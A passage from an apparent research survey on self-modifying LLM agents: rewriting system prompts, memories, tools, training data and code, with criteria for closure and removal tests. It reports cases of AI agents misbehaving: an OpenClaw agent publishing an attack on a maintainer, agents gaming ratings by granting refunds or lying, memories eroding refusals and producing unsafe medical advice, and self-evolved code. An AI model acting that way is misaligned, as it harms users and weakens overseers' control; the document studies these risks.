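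*MetaClaw* (2026) is closer to the coding assistant, because it adapts to the person it serves. It builds up a library of skills and later retrains the model on records of work done after new skills came into use, so the skills affect the weights through those records. If the retrained model also writes the next skills, the weights are part of a loop. A scheduler starts the retraining when the user seems to be away, based on set sleeping hours, keyboard activity and calendar entries. It has little effect on the weights beyond influencing when they change.

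The question of whether something is raw material or a constraint comes up even without training. In *ESI*, the step that revises the prompt takes as input the language model, the old prompt and a record of what happened in the last round. The skill catalogue is not an input, so it affects the new prompt only through the record. If the record is raw material, the prompt depends on the skills indirectly. If the record is a constraint, each link in the chain from skills to record to prompt is direct. The coding assistant avoids this problem when it reads its notes while revising the rule, because the notes then affect the rule directly.

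### File-writing tools and human approval

A file-writing tool also acts after the model has finished. Taken literally, the requirement that no later process contribute to a feature would rule out every design in the table. A note's wording would not survive without the tool that saves it, so every note would depend directly on that tool alone.

That reasoning proves too much, because it would also mean that whatever carries a finished enzyme to its place in the cell displaces everything that gave the enzyme its shape. A more workable rule is that a later step displaces the earlier sources of a feature only if it changes that feature. Saving a note doesn't change its wording, so the wording still depends directly on the prompt and the earlier notes, while the existence of the file depends on the tool. Training is harder to dismiss as mere delivery because it turns sentences into adjustments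 to the model's weights.

A tool that alters what it handles helps produce the agent's constraints. For example, once the coding assistant's index of notes exceeds the scaffold's loading limit, the cut-off helps determine which notes can affect the assistant's behavior.

The same rule covers a human approval step. Suppose the assistant proposes its new line about payment tests and the user has to accept it before it enters CLAUDE.md. The line is there because the user accepted it, but it says what it says because of the notes. Montévil and Mossio require direct dependence for only one relevant feature, so memory and prompt can still form a closed set, with the user as an external constraint who can stop any revision. If the user rewrites the line, its wording depends directly on the user. And a user who accepts everything unread makes no difference to the outcome. By the first condition,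 that approval step isn't a constraint at all, even if the scaffold enforces it. (How well approval protects what the designers intended is a separate matter.)

A program can also approve changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares several methods agents use to revise a document of skills. One of them, SkillOpt, proposes small edits and saves the new version only if its average score on a set of test cases is strictly higher than the old version's. This filter only accepts or rejects edits, but over hundreds of rounds it could shape the document as much as the writer does, so it would be misleading to consider only whether it has influence and not how much.

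### Two other published criteria

Other researchers have drawn the line around self-modifying agents in different places. Tallam divides an agent into five layers:

1. pretraining
2. post-training, which sets the model's defaults and refusals
3. self-narrative, meaning files in which the agent describes itself or its role
4. memory
5. later changes to the weights that the agent's own behaviour helps to bring about

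Tallam considers an agent autopoietically closed only if its outputs help reshape its "substrate", the framework's word for the model's weights, so the threshold is at the fifth layer. Design (e) crosses it, but designs (c) and (d) do not, even though their memory and prompt produce each other.

In other respects Tallam's criterion is looser. It requires only a path from the agent's outputs back to its weights. The path may run through any number of steps that people own, and no two constraints need to produce each other. Design (e) therefore counts as closed for Tallam, even though the strict reading of direct dependence keeps the weights out of Montévil and Mossio's closed set. Neither criterion implies the other, and two people who both call an agent "closed" may be talking about different parts of it.

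*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* sets three conditions for calling an agent self-evolving, and a system has to meet all of them:

- **Direction.** Some signal of success or failure guides the changes. A memory that stores every interaction regardless doesn't qualify.
- **Persistence.** The changes carry over into later sessions.
- **Autonomy.** The agent decides when to change and what to change, without a person approving each step.

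A version of design (b) can meet all three conditions. The survey counts Reflexion, which writes only its memory, as self-evolving, although a memory treated as a single part is not closed. Conversely, if a user approves every revision in design (c), the design fails the autonomy condition but may still be closed. Closure doesn't require direction either, since two files could keep rewriting each other for months without the agent improving at anything.

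The survey divides an agent's state into four components: the model, its "cognitive resources", its tools and its architecture. A formula gives the next state as a function of the present state, the record of what happened and the feedback received. Tallam uses a similar formula. Such formulas show that the present state influences the next one, which is true of any program with a memory. Whether the agent is closed depends on which components influence which, and these general formulas do not specify that.

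The choice of components can even hide the answer. The survey places the system prompt and the memory together under cognitive resources, so design (c) appears as a single component with an arrow to itself and looks just like design (b). Tallam places self-narrative and memory in separate layers, and the cycle between them becomes visible. (It is also these two layers that Tallam's own experiment concerns.)

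### Testing by removal

The arrows in a diagram are guesses until someone tests them. The basic test for any one constraint is to remove the agent's contribution and see whether the constraint would still be there. For the coding assistant, one could give two copies the same tasks and corrections but let only one write notes and edit CLAUDE.md. If both end up with the rule about running tests before a commit, people are supplying it, but if only the copy that can write has it, the rule depends on something the assistant wrote.

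A different test removes the rule itself to see whether behaviour changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* includes a test of this kind, called "state-off" evaluation, which takes the skill document out of the prompt but leaves the saved copy untouched. Such a test can show that a document affects behaviour, but not where the document came from. A claim of closure needs evidence on both points.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026), an account of agency based mainly on living things, sets out a fuller procedure. An investigator first states what is to be explained and over what period, then separates the constraints from the faster processes they channel and maps the dependencies, including those on outside suppliers. The investigator then disturbs each constraint to see whether it matters, interrupts it to see whether the system restores it, and repeats the whole analysis with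 other ways of dividing up the system. A claim of closure is weaker if the system can do without the constraint, fails to regenerate it, or gets it from the experimenter or a host.

Their restoration test is easy to run on an agent, since it only requires deleting a line from a file, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose someone deletes the rule about running tests and the assistant writes it again a week later. The notes may have led it to do so. But the model may also have learned the rule in training, from code by programmers who test before they commit, in which case it might propose the rule to anyone. To distinguish these explanations, the investigator has to delete the rule and the notes together. If the rule still comes back, and the user hasn't asked for it again, the weights are enough to produce it. Its return is then no evidence of closure in an agent that can't change its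 weights.

Deleting only the notes can also mislead. If the notes and the weights would each be enough to produce the rule, removing either one changes nothing, and a careless tester would conclude that neither matters. Only removing or replacing both would show that the rule depends on them. This is much harder with weights, because nobody can delete a habit from a model the way they can delete a line from the notes. The nearest equivalents are to run the same files with a different model or, in design (e), to retrain without the examples the agent wrote and compare particular behaviours.

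An intervention can also change more than the investigator intended. Deleting a file of notes removes their content, but it also shortens the model's input and leaves a heading with nothing under it. This matters in ReasoningBank's results, where removing the lessons hurt performance but replacing them with nonsense mostly did not. A better test of the notes' content is to replace them with irrelevant notes of about the same length and form.

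Finally, the same model given the same files can produce different text, so one run is weak evidence. Suppose the rule returned in eight out of ten runs with the original notes in place and in two out of ten with irrelevant ones. The notes would then account for much of the return but not all of it. Such results fit López-Díaz and Gershenson's proposal for reporting closure, which gives each constraint a number between 0 and 1 rather than giving the whole system a yes or no. The number reflects how strong the evidence is that the constraint matters, that the system regenerates it and that nobody outside keeps supplying it.

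## Agents that rewrite their own system prompts

An agent that rewrites its system prompt works in a loop. In the version that Oleg Stroganov built for *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, the prompt starts out empty, and each round has five steps:

1. The model reads the current prompt and a handover message from the previous round.
2. It drafts a new prompt.
3. It holds test conversations with a copy of itself that runs on the draft, and records what it finds.
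4. It commits the draft, abandons it and tries again, or declares convergence, which ends the run because the model sees nothing left to improve.
5. A committed draft becomes the current prompt, and the model writes a handover message for the next round explaining the change.

Each round therefore produces two texts, and both are inputs to the next round. If the old prompt influences the new message and the old message influences the new prompt, the two produce each other, as memory and prompt do in design (c). Without the message, the prompt would influence only its own next version. Stroganov reports no runs without the message, so it is unknown whether the message makes enough difference to count as a constraint.

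### Why a self-description acts as a rule

In Stroganov's loop, the model that rewrites the prompt follows an instruction he wrote and uses a tool to look up the current version. A deployed agent usually has its own text in its input already. According to OpenClaw's *system prompt* documentation, the scaffold normally adds SOUL.md, the agent's self-description, to the model's input on every turn. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that Hermes, a similar agent, reads its SOUL.md when a session starts, so an edit takes effect only in the next session.

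In both agents, nothing in the input marks "you are decisive" as a description and "answer in English" as an order. When a scaffold puts the description at the start of every conversation, the model tends to produce text that fits it, which makes the description more accurate.

### Six models and an empty prompt

Stroganov ran the loop on six models, three times under each of three instructions, for 54 runs in total. The "freedom" instruction set no goal and allowed the model to do nothing. "Happiness" asked for a happier version of the model, and "improvement" asked for a better one, leaving the model to decide what "better" meant. Runs normally stopped after 20 rounds if they had not converged. The table shows how many runs ended with the model declaring convergence and what share of its drafts each model discarded.

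| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | All runs | Drafts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% | 4% |

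Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and much less on the instruction. That is true of the two Claude models, which converged in every run whatever the instruction. But the instruction mattered a great deal for the other four models, which together converged in 9 of 12 runs under "freedom", 3 of 12 under "happiness" and 1 of 12 under "improvement", an open-ended request to get better.

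Discarding drafts goes with stopping, but only loosely. Gemini-3 Pro threw away nearly half of its drafts and still rarely converged.

Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue past the 20-round limit to 101 rounds to see whether it would stop on its own. The model never declared convergence. The prompt stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words for most of the run, while about 30% of the prompt's distinct words were new in a typical round across GPT-4o's improvement runs. In round 50, the model justified its edit as a "remarkable evolution" in empathy and ethics. The edit kept all eight sections of the prompt and changed labels and adjectives, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering".

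Other models failed to stop in other ways. Grok-4 kept lengthening a list of virtues, and in one round it added only the words "health literacy". Under "happiness", Gemini-3 Pro gave itself a series of personas, each criticising the one before. The Gardener replaced the Weaver on the grounds that a tapestry doesn't grow, but the Weaver returned a few rounds later. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead cut a prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

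### The values that came back

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model. For GPT-4o, the count for honesty includes words such as "accurate" and "transparent". A search of the 134 prompts written under "freedom" found no words connected with deception, domination or seizing power.

These three values most likely come from the models' weights. They were already in the first prompt each model wrote, when it had no earlier prompt to preserve them from. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, with no system prompt and no loop. Each model's final prompts resembled its own plain answers more than they resembled the other models' answers, though the margins were small. The same would explain the rule about running tests, which returns after someone deletes it because the model learned it in training. A value that the weights can supply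 in any round will seem stable even if the prompt does nothing to carry it forward, so stability alone doesn't show that the loop preserves values.

The wording was less stable than the short list suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt at some point lost all its words for at least one of four basic values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and admitting uncertainty.

### Whether the changes were improvements

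Stroganov audited a sample of the edits from the improvement runs. For each edit, he took a question the model had used in its own tests and generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, running on the old prompt, then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict counted only if the same answer won both times. The audit excluded Gemini-3 Pro because Google no longer offered it.

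| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Sixteen of these comparisons test the first edit, when the old prompt was empty. The self-written prompt did better in 9 of them and worse in 5, so writing a prompt was only somewhat better than having none. In the other 60, one self-written prompt replaced another, and the new prompt did better in 9, did worse in 11 and made no reliable difference in 40. Any benefit came mostly from the first edit. The Claude models look good in the table partly because they made few later edits.

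In GPT-4o's row, all 20 verdicts flipped when the order of the answers changed. The answers may have been equally good, or GPT-4o, which was also the judge, may always favour the answer in a certain position. Either way, GPT-4o could not tell its new answers from its old ones, although it had justified each edit as progress.

The models ran their own tests, but across 631 notes and justifications from the improvement runs, none of them raised the possibility that a draft had done better by luck, or repeated a test to check.

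The audit is the study's only measure of behaviour, and it relies on each model's opinion of its own answers. The other results describe the text of the prompts, which can change independently of the agent's conduct. For example, a prompt can still list honesty as a value after the agent has become less honest. Three runs per combination is very few, since one different outcome would move a result by a third. The developers have since replaced all six models with newer ones, and GPT-4o was already old when the experiments began, so the convergence rates are a poor guide to current agents.

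### Undoing an edit

Stroganov's prompts were never tested with real users, and nobody tried to undo them. Tallam tested what happens when someone restores an agent's original self-description after the agent has built up memories under a different one. Tallam wrote both descriptions, so the experiment examines the effects of an edit, not an agent's decision to make one. The original called the agent "careful, thorough, and uncertainty-aware", and the edited version called it "concise, decisive, and action-oriented".

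Two of the four groups also went through a training phase, in which users repeatedly asked for speed and confidence and the scaffold decided what to store. All four groups then did the same five tasks, such as deciding whether to install an emergency security patch with incomplete data or what to do about a suspicious payment. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers, and GPT-4.1 scored them from 1 to 7 on how strongly they showed the decisive style and on how well they matched the description the agent had at that moment.

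| Group | Self-description | Memories from training | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original, restored | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The second row is good evidence that a self-description can act as a rule, because a few sentences, without any accompanying memories, raised the score from 2.0 to the top of the scale.

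The last row is the one Tallam emphasises. Restoring the original description did not restore the original behaviour. The hysteresis ratio is the share of a behavioural change that remains after the edit that began it has been undone:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change remained, though the share depends on which score is used. GPT-4.1 also rated how thorough the answers were. That score fell from 7.0 in the control group to 3.8 with the edit and memories, then recovered only to 4.0, so 94% of the change remained. For the tendency to favour immediate action, 65% remained.

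A more serious problem is that the experiment has no control group that kept the original description throughout and received the same training messages. One of those messages includes the request "please remember that for this team, speed and momentum matter more than completeness". An agent that stores this request and later gives quick, confident answers is doing what its user asked, regardless of its earlier self-description.

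Suppose the missing group had scored x for decisive style. With the messages held constant, the edit would have raised the score by 7.0 − x, and 5.4 − x of that would have remained after the revert. The ratio would then be:

(5.4 − x) / (7.0 − x)

Tallam's results are consistent with x being 2.0, 4.4 or 5.4. If the messages had no effect without the edit, x would be 2.0 and the ratio would still be 0.68. If x were 4.4, the ratio would be 0.38. If x were 5.4, the ratio would be zero, and the whole residue would come from the users' requests.

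The edit could still have had a lasting effect by influencing which messages the scaffold stored or how it worded them. Restoring the original description would then leave part of that effect in place. Comparing the notes saved under each description would be a simple way to check.

Tallam ran a second experiment with two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and replaced the users' requests with 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam used a program that turns text into lists of numbers to measure how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the control group's answer. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80.

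These ratios are higher than 0.68, but they can't show that an edit leaves a residue. The 50 items were fixed in advance, so the edited description had no influence on them. Once its original description was restored, an agent received exactly the same input as one that had been given the same items but whose description had never changed. The ratios therefore reflect how 50 extra items affect an answer. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of memory from a general sensitivity to changed input, and plans a larger study that includes a group whose memory is cleared. That study would show whether the items matter. Showing that the edit itself leaves a residue would require the agent to write its own memories, one set under each description.

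### Self-edited files in deployed agents

OpenClaw invites its agents to rewrite SOUL.md. The best-known documented case is an agent called MJ Rathbun, which published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February 2026 and described the project as a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

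Shambaugh reproduces the agent Rathbun's SOUL.md file in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and includes the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The current version of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* has none of these, but it includes an instruction, missing from Rathbun's file, to check before taking public actions that nobody requested.

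The agent may have written the combative lines, since the file included an invitation to edit it, many of the lines read like a model's prose, and the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been added. But some lines contain mistakes that suggest a human author, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment", and the operator had a reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator supplied several lines and the agent added or changed others. He puts the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75%, but that figure covers both the case where the operator wrote the file and the case where the agent edited it.

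The agent may therefore have edited the file itself, but this is not established. Dated copies of the file would probably show whether it did, but Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so one model may have written a line that another later followed.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes a better-documented case, in which six agents built on OpenClaw ran for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a limited budget, and running out counted as death. The first agent initially woke every five minutes, and overnight it spent most of its daily budget on waking up only to go back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose the name sami and rewrote its SOUL file around a message: "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here."

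The people who ran the system report that the agent rewrote its SOUL file and describe what led up to the change. They don't report how its behaviour differed afterwards, so it is unclear whether the new text constrained the agent. The design allows for a closed set of constraints. A background process proposes edits to the file based on patterns in memory, and the scaffold loads the file each time the agent wakes, when it can influence what the agent does and records next. But nobody has tested these links by removing them, and Masumori and colleagues claim neither closure nor autopoiesis.

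Masumori and colleagues also edited the agents' instructions during the deployment. In late April they removed a clause in OpenClaw's default prompt that told agents not to pursue self-preservation, and began describing the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". Activity that no message had prompted rose steeply afterward. The researchers think their edit plausibly drove much of the increase, but say they can't cleanly separate its effect from anything that emerged by itself.

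Some researchers already guard against self-editing. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a study of thirteen OpenClaw agents, none of which had permission to write to its own SOUL.md. The stated reason was to prevent the personality drift that Shambaugh had documented, but his account does not establish that such drift occurred. The precaution is still sensible, because the experiment varies SOUL.md and the experimenters need to control its contents. But it may not keep an agent's self-description fixed. OpenClaw normally loads a memory file alongside SOUL.md if one exists, so an agent that can still write to its memory could put "don't stand down" there instead.

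## Agents that write their own memories, tools and training data

An agent that cannot edit its self-description can still change its later behaviour by saving notes, writing tools or, in some research systems, generating examples used to retrain its model. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested each route for unintended harm, which they call misevolution.

They describe an agent as four parts, θ = (M, mem, T, W). These are the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, which is the order in which the scaffold calls the model and combines its answers. As in Tallam's similar formula, an update function f turns the present agent, the history h of what it did and the feedback r into the next agent:

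θ′ = f(θ, h, r)

The designer chooses f to maximize total utility u(h, r) over many tasks, and u usually measures performance. If the designer doesn't include safety in u, an update that makes an agent more capable but less likely to refuse harmful requests counts as progress.

Three of the experiments ended with RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code. The agents had practised only on ordinary programming.

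| What changed | System and model | Practice | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Repairing software | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Programming exercises | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Coding tasks it set itself | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Coding tasks it set itself | 32.5% | 5.0% |

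The falls are large, but they probably have different causes, and it is not always clear how much the agent's own writing contributed.

### Memories of ordinary work

SE-Agent condenses its attempts at a task into strategies, stores them as text and adds them to the model's input for later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 50 software repair problems. The model refused 159 of 160 malicious requests without the resulting memories in its input, and 87 with them. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33, and the other 40 requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

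The prompt's wording also changed. The original prompt was a single sentence calling the model a helpful coding assistant. The later one also suggested using the strategies and memories to complete the current task, and that wording alone might make refusals rarer.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the memories' effect. The agents gathered memories only from harmless web and household tasks and then received harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests with memories than without. The increase was 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, a test of web browsing, and 3 to 12 points on SafeAgentBench, a test of household tasks. For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the memories with additional system instructions of the same length. The table gives the average share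 of harmful requests the agents carried out.

| Test | No memories | Memories | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| SafeAgentBench | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Longer input explains almost none of the increase, but the extra text used to test this was in the system instructions and wasn't presented as past experience. The agents used ReasoningBank, the memory system in which replacing the lessons with nonsense barely reduced the success rate. Labelling text as experience might make a model more inclined to act, whatever the text contains. Giving the agents irrelevant memories in the same position as the real ones would show whether the label alone has this effect.

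Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the agent carried over a routine that was harmless in its original setting, such as lighting something in a kitchen. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's commands, which means the agent had looked safe partly because its commands didn't work.

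Memories of refusing can have the opposite effect. When the researchers added refusals of harmful tasks to the agents' memory store, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also fewer harmless ones.

### Memories that come with ratings

An agent may also store how well users received its actions. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent sees six past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful, and then a new request. In one case, the memories favour reassurance, and a medical agent advises a user who has been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no memories.

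The researchers wrote these memories themselves, so the test measures how strongly a model follows a record, no matter who wrote it. The prompt also steers the model towards ratings. In the customer service cases, for example, it defines success as a satisfaction score of at least 90.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test on 11 newer models, again with prepared memories. The two studies share several authors, so the second is not an independent replication. The averages below come from ten cases per scenario.

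| Scenario | Unsafe without memories | Unsafe with memories |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any scenario, with or without memories. GPT-5.2 gave none in finance but was unsafe in every customer service case with memories. Newer models can therefore still be vulnerable, though not all are. In sales, unlike in the earlier study, nearly half the responses were unsafe before any memories were present. The newest models in the test date from December 2025.

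In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent built up its own record of its actions and their ratings over 100 rounds with simulated customers. The researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then abruptly became unsafe. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 it had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

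Memories influence actions and actions become memories, but the ratings come from outside this loop. Under one evaluator prompt published with the simulations, a sales agent gets a high score only if it lies about a product. An agent that learns to lie to such a customer is adapting to an external constraint, even though it keeps its own record.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to see how much an agent's own stored answers add to the effect of misleading memories. The benchmark starts each agent with a mixture of correct and misleading memories, asks related questions over three rounds and stores the agent's answers along the way. Qwen3-235B gave misled answers to 76.9% of the questions in round one, before it had stored anything, and to the same share in round three. When a simulated user also praised risky answers and criticised cautious ones, the round-three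 figure was 83.1%. On tasks with tools, the round-three figure was 83.1% without the biased feedback and 90.4% with it. Most of this model's misled answers were therefore due to the memories it was given at the start.

An agent can also falsely "remember" having permission to do something. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes EAL-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. If the coding assistant saved one such note, every later session could proceed without asking the user.

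Self-written text can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. They then tested four models on 30 web pages containing hidden or deceptive instructions, using either the original SOUL.md file or a version that one of the agents had rewritten. With the rewritten file, the number of pages that fooled the model fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 11 to 10 for Qwen3-235B, and from 1 to 0 for MiniMax-M2.1, whose agent had rewritten the file. The researchers attribute the improvement to the many forum posts about security. Agents that read something else might have become less safe.

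### Tools and workflows

When an agent saves a tool, the scaffold can offer it again for any task that resembles the first. Shao and colleagues tested whether such reuse is safe with 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might first write a tool that unpacks an archive, then receive an archive whose file names are designed to overwrite system files. On average, eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, but that is the result for GPT-4o alone, the worst of the eight.

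In 34.5% of all cases the saved tool was flawed, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. So only about half of the failures came from the tool the agent had produced. The test shows that saved tools carry flaws forward, but it doesn't show that saving tools creates more flaws, because an agent that wrote new code each time might repeat the same mistakes.

A tool that is adequate for one job can cause harm when an agent reuses it for another. In one case, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from a customer database. It later used the same tool on medical records. The tool left in each patient's age and postal code, which can be enough to identify someone.

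Liu and colleagues found unsafe reuse in 24% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, with nine other models in between. These rates are lower than the earlier ones, but they count only failures in which the agent reused a saved tool. The report also gives a rate of zero before the agents began to evolve, which is true by definition because an agent with no saved tools cannot reuse one.

Agents can also choose tools that other people wrote, in which case someone else has produced the constraint. When Shao and colleagues planted malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools, the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time.

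AFlow changes the agent's workflow, starting in this case with a single call to the model. After 20 rounds of trying variations, it ended with a workflow that looks harmless: the model writes three answers, and a further call selects the best. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to prefer the more detailed answer, so it could choose working malicious code over a mock-up.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model refuses 36.3% of the time on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do:

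0.363³ ≈ 0.048

The workflow would then refuse 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. But attempts at the same request are not independent, because the model refuses some requests much more reliably than others. Selection alone may therefore explain less of the fall in refusals than the closeness of the two figures suggests. Still, a workflow can weaken refusals without changing the model.

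### Training data

When an agent writes its own training data, that data governs its later behavior by changing its weights. In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between setting coding tasks and solving them. A program runs the code to check each answer, and training rewards the model for correct solutions and for setting tasks at a difficulty it can learn from.

Shao and colleagues compared four such models before and after this training. The models' share of safe responses on HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. In runs of 200 training steps, the decline was gradual, unlike the sudden change in the customer service agent. The two coding models refused less than a third of requests for malicious code before the training and almost none afterwards. This before-and-after comparison cannot show whether training on coding tasks written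 by people would have had the same effect.

SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trains on tasks that a second component generates to suit its current ability. After training, its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall and from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites. In one example, the agent declined before training to edit a frightening picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, but did so after training.

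These systems changed the model's behaviour as a side effect of practice. SEAL is instead designed to change the weights in a chosen way, by fine-tuning a model on its own statements about a passage. Zweiger and colleagues measured how many questions about the passage the model could then answer without seeing it.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
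| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model's score on single passages rose from 39.7% to 47.0% because it learned to write better training material for itself. Statements written by a larger model worked almost as well on this test, so the benefit doesn't depend on the model writing its own. On visual puzzles, where the model chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them, its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. That test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because a training setup designed by people could solve them.

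The usefulness of training data depends on the model that learns from it. Statements that helped an earlier version may be useless to a later one, so Zweiger and colleagues generated and scored new ones with the current version each time. When the model learned one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. A change in weights may therefore fade as the model makes further changes, even if it is hard to reverse deliberately.

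People still supplied the passages, the questions, the training program and the reward rule. Cheong and colleagues note that a system's self-edits could in principle be arbitrary code, but in their system and in SEAL the edits cover only training data and settings.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model might also write its own test questions, so it could learn from texts that have none. This would remove one of the main external constraints on what it learns. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that self-written tests can favour a revised system even when it does worse on tests it cannot influence.

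### An agent that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that applies the loop to an agent's code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the newer system tries each change and measures the result. It starts with one coding agent, which has a command line and a simple file editor, and repeats these steps 80 times:

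1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents wrote an editor that could change part of a file without replacing all of it, and a workflow that made several attempts and picked the best. The best evolved agent also outperformed the original with a model that was not used in the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of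 the SWE-bench problems and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

One comparison used a second version of the system in which the original agent made every modification, so improvements to the evolved agents could not affect how later agents were made. Progress was good at first and then levelled off. This suggests that the self-written code helped to produce better code. The memory and tool experiments mostly do not test this link.

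*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* points out that an agent may contain parts of the update function f that changes it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent includes the code that carries out an edit but not the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues also prevented the agents from changing the model's weights, the benchmarks, the way the archive was maintained or the time limits. They ran the agents in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer, and monitored the agents' changes. They found no sign of harmful behaviour, although the scores that guided selection measured only programming ability.

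Later systems change different parts of this arrangement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another successor, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. Such an agent can alter how it will change next time, which leaves fewer external constraints on its development.

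The benchmarks used to test an agent can also have lasting effects on the instructions it writes. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a poisoned benchmark can lead a coding agent to adopt unsafe instructions that still affect its descendants after they have evolved further on clean tasks.

### Models that help to build their successors

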